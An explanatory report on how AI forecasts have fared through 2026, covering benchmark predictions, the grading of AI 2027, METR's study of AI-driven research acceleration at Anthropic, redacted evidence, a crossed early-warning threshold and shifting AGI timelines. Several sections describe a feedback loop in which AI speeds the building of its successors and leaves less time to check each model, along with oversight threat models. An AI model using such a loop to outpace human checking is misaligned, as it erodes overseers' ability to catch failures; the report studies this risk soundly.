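The table gives two starting scores for some benchmarks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts, which raised the overall median. The group's FrontierMath forecast was therefore accurate partly because the survey stayed open after the announcement.

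These forecasters were nevertheless well ahead of LEAP. Todd, who was more bullish than most of that panel, predicted in August 2025 that FrontierMath scores would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group had correctly expected 40 per cent by the end of 2025. So by then, benchmark progress had exceeded the expectations of a broad panel of experts but roughly matched those of people who followed AI closely and expected it to move fast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

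Older records are just as mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated language models on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. But across all 38 questions with an answer by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate and pandemics, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, covering 32 milestones, and describes their forecasts as a whole as "just right".

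### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group included many numbers so that it could check the scenario later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the same group, gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

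| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Valuation of $500bn | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they put the pace of progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. At that speed, a development the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months to arrive.

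The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the writers averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating. With every prediction weighted equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. The writers also corrected an error in the graph of time horizons they had shared in 2025, which had made the forecast too steep. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 of the pace in a central run of the model that the graph should have shown.

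*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) repeated the exercise and raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. By then, revenue was far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Whether 70 to 90 per cent is a good result depends on what sort of forecast the scenario was. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they began writing. Todd describes it as a modal forecast, the single most likely course of events, which for these writers came earlier than the median. If Todd is right, the writers thought events would probably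 move more slowly than in the scenario, as they have.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 and finds it mostly accurate. He expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He predicted trouble from AI propaganda too early, and it did not become the problem he expected.

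Naam would grade the scenario much more harshly, because he calculates that it overestimates the length of task AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. But its writers made their forecast for tasks like METR's, and Naam acknowledges that they expected real work to be harder.

### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders seldom say how to measure their predictions. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within 12. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) charitably read the 90 per cent prediction as covering only Anthropic's code, and concluded a month after the September deadline that even this had probably not come true.

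Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If he was right, Amodei's first prediction came true one to four months late and his second came true on time. But this was an employee's remark about a product he runs, not a measurement.

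The same month, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest. That prediction will probably fail, given the short horizons that Naam gives for real work at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 looks even less likely to come true. Redwood Research put its chances at about 6 per cent.

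Other leaders' forecasts have missed by more. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, marks as mostly false. Altman had expected more entry-level office jobs to disappear by May 2026, when he said he was "delighted to be wrong." The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives softened these predictions.

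Some forecasters also push their dates back as those dates approach. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a copy of Todd's 2025 article, recalled that Amodei had predicted something much like AGI in two to three years, and about 20 months later was still predicting it in two to three years. These cases suggest that company leaders' forecasts are less accurate than Todd's rule of six to 18 months implies. The rule fits Amodei's prediction about code but not the predictions about jobs or superhuman intelligence, which are more than slightly late.

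### Whether today's forecasts should move earlier

The choice of which forecasts to score strongly affects the result. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five of them. Four had failed, all because they overestimated progress, and the fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Bold claims attract attention, so a list of loud predictions will include many that overestimated the speed of progress.

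Surveys built on benchmarks have the opposite bias and tend to show that forecasters underestimated progress. Researchers design a new benchmark so that current models fail most of it, and a score of 2 per cent has far more room to rise than to fall. Companies then train their models on the skills it measures. An analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd adds that he misread low scores. On the steep part of the curve, going from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so anyone who expects equal steps in percentage points will underestimate later gains.

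Questions about society are harder to word fairly. LEAP also asked its panelists whether progress by 2030 would look slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28 per cent chance and the rapid one 23 per cent. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario assumed more progress than many forecasters expect, for example in household robots, so those forecasters had no scenario that fitted their view.

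Forecasts of adoption have a different record from forecasts of test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Shopping agents have disappointed, with Observer describing underwhelming results from a checkout service that OpenAI piloted with the retailer Walmart. But revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts. The AI Digest group expected about half of the actual figure for 2025, and superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, a level the companies had passed by July. Adoption has therefore not simply lagged behind test scores, since customers are paying for AI sooner than forecasters expected, even though its effects on jobs and output do not yet appear in the statistics.

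One forecast of AI adoption was too low but may still have overestimated how fast adoption would grow. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7 per cent. But the institute had shown them a starting value of 2 per cent for late 2024, which the economists behind it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent. The forecasters had therefore expected the share to double, whereas it rose by only about 40 per cent if the 5.7 per cent comes from the revised series.

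Many of the failed benchmark forecasts also have a single cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Everyone who did this forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Todd says that he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. A forecaster who has already adopted the faster trend would count the same surprise twice by moving the date of AGI earlier again because of these misses.

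In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the questions than people who expected it later. Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the scores mean less. A wrong benchmark forecast is therefore only weak evidence of a wrong AGI forecast.

The case for moving a forecast date is much stronger when the error is in an input used to calculate it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines a well-known model by Cotra that pointed to the 2050s. The model relied on the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and Cotra underestimated that growth. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 12 years, then learns that the input driving it grows 50 per cent faster than assumed. If nothing else changes, the milestone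 is eight years away.

The same arithmetic moves other forecasts later. Progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, so anyone who planned around that scenario should allow more time. Anyone who planned around LEAP's median benchmark forecasts should allow less. The two corrections bring the extremes closer together.

Forecasts of dangerous abilities matter more for testing than forecasts of AGI, and even the AI Digest group underestimated how fast these abilities would develop. Its forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, its largest error on any benchmark. It also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which OpenAI did. A single outcome can't refute a 30 per cent forecast, but Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasoning and found that many had not expected models to give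 novices meaningful help with such weapons and had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on dangerous skills.

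## How much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever drove it will stay equally strong. That assumption fails if AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Past rates would then understate future ones, and AGI could arrive well before the dates projected from METR's and Epoch's trend lines. The speed of AI research is therefore the most important evidence for an imminent arrival.

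AI speeds up AI research through a feedback loop, which Luisa Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A company gives coding and experiments to its model, so a stronger model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the next one arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build its successor.

Some invented figures show how much the loop could matter. Suppose AGI needs six more years of progress at the old rate. If progress is now twice as fast and stays at that speed, AGI arrives in three years. If it is now twice as fast and its speed keeps doubling every year, AGI arrives in about 19 months.

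Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to 20 times faster. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, told the magazine that only dozens of top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company with an AI that matched them could run thousands or even millions of copies of it.

The easiest improvements to AI tend to come first, so later ones take more research. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and adding more researchers doesn't supply it. Progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

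### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of the evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the AI companies themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

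METR's team saw unreleased models' test scores, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and records of headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic provided most of what METR requested but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. It then asked its staff for an overall judgement that also took the confidential evidence into account.

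| Estimate | Pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR staff's judgement for October 2026 | about 2 (plausibly 1.3–3) |

A pace of 1.9 means that in one year Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at its old rate. The staff's judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, though some disagreement remained.

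Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with all developers misleading. Anthropic has sped up by either figure, but at 1.4 times the old rate, six years of progress would take more than four years instead of three.

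Some of the evidence isn't public because it comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

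Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. This helps reconcile METR's result with the steady growth Epoch found among the best public models. Anthropic could also have sped up while catching up with its rivals, without the industry's best models improving any faster.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's own list of ways it could be wrong. It may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, if causes other than AI mattered more than it thought, or if the index leans too heavily on tasks that are easy to check. It may have underestimated the acceleration if the most recent growth is faster still, or if the index has missed gains in real-world use.

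METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Returns to research effort usually diminish and progress depends on computing power, so it expected that Anthropic would need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to achieve one. The finding went against this expectation, which makes wishful interpretation less likely.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI adds 0.8, and without it the pace would be 1.2. AI adds only 0.24 under METR's low figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, and 1.6 under its high figure of 3. That range is nearly sevenfold even if the 80 per cent is exactly right, and METR considers that number very uncertain too.

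The guess applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year. METR believes other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez argues that none of them explains why it has lasted.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration in the models' progress. Anthropic did use more computing power than before, but METR found no matching acceleration in that increase.

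The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation. According to Naam's summary of their work in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only computing power for training, and a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments. Spending on running AI agents counts both as higher spending and as AI doing research. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

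METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a serious one. But its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in this finding.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them and rarely contributes on its own. Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR's result is therefore evidence that people work faster with AI, which is the early part of the loop, and not that AI is building its successors without them.

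### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe.

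Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a fuller explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said the exact causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and he feared that revealing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

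His reason is a good one for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding figures that would reveal the size of an effect and not how to reproduce it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published detailed data on how well AI does the company's internal work.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. But publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question, because much of what was withheld could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

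Both organisations also have interests at stake. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose progress has doubled. METR is funded by donations but depends on companies for access, and it admits that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

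Anthropic also cancelled, midway through, METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the only figures are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic considers this estimate conservative.

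### The warning threshold

Anthropic had committed to act before AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, the company planned to make its models harder to steal by then and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Whether it has reached this threshold therefore matters in practice.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares that version with the private one that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

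METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released on the same day as its main assessment, examined the claim. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

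Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and no available method can measure it. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so METR could not have shown whether Anthropic's pace was above or below two. For the same reason, Anthropic did not have the evidence to claim outright that its pace was below two. A threshold at which precautions must be ready works only if the company acts when it might have crossed it, because the pace could be well above two by the time the data are clear.

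This was the second time in 2026 that METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning on the subject. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that its argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One gap in the argument was the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

### Why the staff's own estimates are weak evidence

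Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than METR's figures suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of a job but no faster at the other half finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. If the job also has to wait for an experiment to run, the gain is even smaller.

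*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article by Redwood Research, describes a fourfold productivity gain as very unlikely. A gain that large would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its employees could fit four hours of work into every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing as well as their coding.

Surveys with more careful questions produce lower estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed to exaggerate value. For example, AI may make it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so even these lower estimates are consistent with growing help from AI.

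The strongest reason to distrust such answers is METR's 2025 randomised trial. METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI. In a LessWrong thread by the user wunan, a commenter cited the trial as a reason to disbelieve a reported doubling of productivity among heavy AI users.

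The trial is now old, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models help. By February 2026, METR had data from a follow-up on how AI speeds up developers, but many developers had left some of their tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the follow-up likely understated the benefit. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, even right after using it.

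Anthropic also has internal measures that are more definite than opinions, including its R&D Automation Index, which grades each kind of AI research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today reports that the share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

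The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast research goes. If the 26 per cent stopped taking any human time and nothing else changed, people would finish all the work about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, the rest of the gain would have to come from work in which AI only assists. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI's work carries risks. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the company graded both months in the same way.

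The volume of code is easier to count, but it is a weaker measure of results. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's first paper on time horizons, nevertheless thinks the figure implies a large gain in researchers' output. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

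In a simple version of such a model, research output grows with the amount of code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the share of research that consists of coding, and everything else is held fixed. If *s* is one third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. If half of that code is padding, useful code grows only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. An eightfold increase in code can therefore result in a far smaller increase in finished research.

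### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The main evidence against AI rapidly taking over research comes from Anthropic's rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures on how often its models completed internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its own series in November. Naam used these data to compare how well AI performs at work with how well it performs on benchmarks.

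Naam found 80 per cent horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. From the models' benchmark scores, he would have expected roughly six hours at Google and nine at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. His 16-minute figure for OpenAI is already higher than the company's own, because he adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models used.

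Some of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. That would account for much of the gap, and Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. In other figures from OpenAI, however, its success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, which multiplied the odds of success by 2.85. On METR's curve with *k* = 1, the time horizon would have grown by the same factor, doubling about every four and a half months, which is close to the pace on METR's own tasks.

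The result therefore depends on which months and success rate one chooses. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who trust a model more will give it harder jobs, which lowers its success rate even as it improves. Or they may have learned which jobs suit it, which would raise its success rate.

Naam's figures and METR's do not directly contradict each other. Naam estimates the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete at OpenAI and Google, while METR estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving on benchmarks. Capability can be low and still rise quickly. METR also limits its claim to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the acceleration extends to the messier tasks Naam examines.

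Unreliable AI can also speed up research if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, and AI succeeds at it 46 per cent of the time. If giving the instructions and checking the result takes ten minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever AI fails, the average time is 10 + 0.54 × 120 = 75 minutes, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. If instructing and checking take an hour, the average rises to 125 minutes, which is longer than the task takes without AI. This may have happened to some of the developers in METR's trial.

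Naam's data weigh against the idea that a doubled pace will soon lead to full automation. A company could hardly take people out of research if AI fails at one in five 15-minute tasks, unless other AI systems reliably caught the failures. As long as people have to catch them, the time people have for checking limits how fast AI can help build better AI.

So far, the two sides have measured different things at different companies. Anthropic could publish success rates for its internal tasks, as OpenAI and Google have done. OpenAI and Google could let METR measure whether their models are also improving faster than before.

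## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050.

Most other forecasts fall between these dates. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, forecast the first general AI system for October 2032. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Older surveys gave later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*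 includes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would rather keep than the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
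| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI", smarter than top humans in most domains | Early 2027 | None stated |
| OpenAI | 2026 | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | All the brain's cognitive capabilities | 2030, plus or minus a year | None stated |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI, including some robotics | October 2032 | None stated |
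| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Same | Median 2050; middle half 2039–2065 | Same |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
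| AI Impacts' researchers | Late 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Same |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's definition | 25% by 2048 | None stated |

### How METR's estimate became a forecast of 2027

Before November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland as saying that his own median had been about 2030. METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That report was the largest single reason Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts.

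Lifland and colleagues calculated from those two numbers that AI alone sped up the pace by a factor of 1.7. Two simple calculations give about the same result. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.2 instead of 2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67. Splitting the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.

The estimated speed-up due to AI depends heavily on which of METR's figures for the overall pace is used. The low figure of 1.3 gives a speed-up of about 1.2, the 1.4 that METR found when it included every developer's models gives 1.3, and the high figure of 3 gives more than 2.

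The figure of 1.7 surprised the forecasters because it measures the speed-up in overall progress. Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than that, since research also needs computing power for experiments. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

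The model gave such low odds partly because of a change the group had made a year earlier. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed a smaller boost to research before that point.

The 1.7 figure was well above what Kokotajlo's August estimates implied. Lifland and colleagues reported his estimate that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. At that rate, coding would be about 2.5 times as fast three months later. If coding makes up a third of research, the simple model used earlier for Anthropic's code output implies that overall research output would rise by a factor of 2.5^(1/3), or about 1.36. A factor of 1.7 would require coding to be nearly five times as fast.

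Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected the higher figure. Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report.

The group then projected the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

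| Method | What it assumes | Projected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line for research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue | The recent pace continues but does not increase | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Staff estimates are reliable enough to show the trend | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | The recent trend in that share continues | Late 2027 |
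| Growth in AI's help per point on the capability index | Each point keeps adding more help than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match 1.7 | The rest of the model is sound | February 2027 (median) |

The February date is the most fragile. To get it, the forecasters discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 speed-up. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. That fits poorly with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI rarely contributed on its own. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the projected date moved later because the model then implied slower growth.

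The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They have not determined why their earlier model was wrong. A model that has just failed may still give the right date. Its restricted version agrees with the simpler projections, but this is limited evidence because several of them start from the same data about one company.

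### What the public cannot check

Rodriguez explains that outsiders can hardly check how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. The estimate of 1.7 therefore depends on METR's judgement. If AI accounted for 40 per cent of the acceleration, the same arithmetic would give about 1.3.

METR's conclusion that it saw no serious obstacle to further acceleration has the same weakness. Extending the trend through 2027 depends on that conclusion being correct, and Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

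Some of the projections could still be made without METR's figure for AI's share. The straight-line projection for research taste depends mainly on how fast models have been improving, and the projection from automation levels uses a graph that Anthropic published. The projection from staff estimates of productivity gives the latest date, mid-2028, even though employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps. But Anthropic's staff or models supplied the ratings for the last two projections, so neither is an independent check.

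Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, among those most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

People who broadly accept the report still disagree about what follows from it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, thinks there is a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones reports that most people in the same circle think such extreme risks are a few years away.

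### How often the dates move

Even before METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates were getting earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, his median was November 2027.

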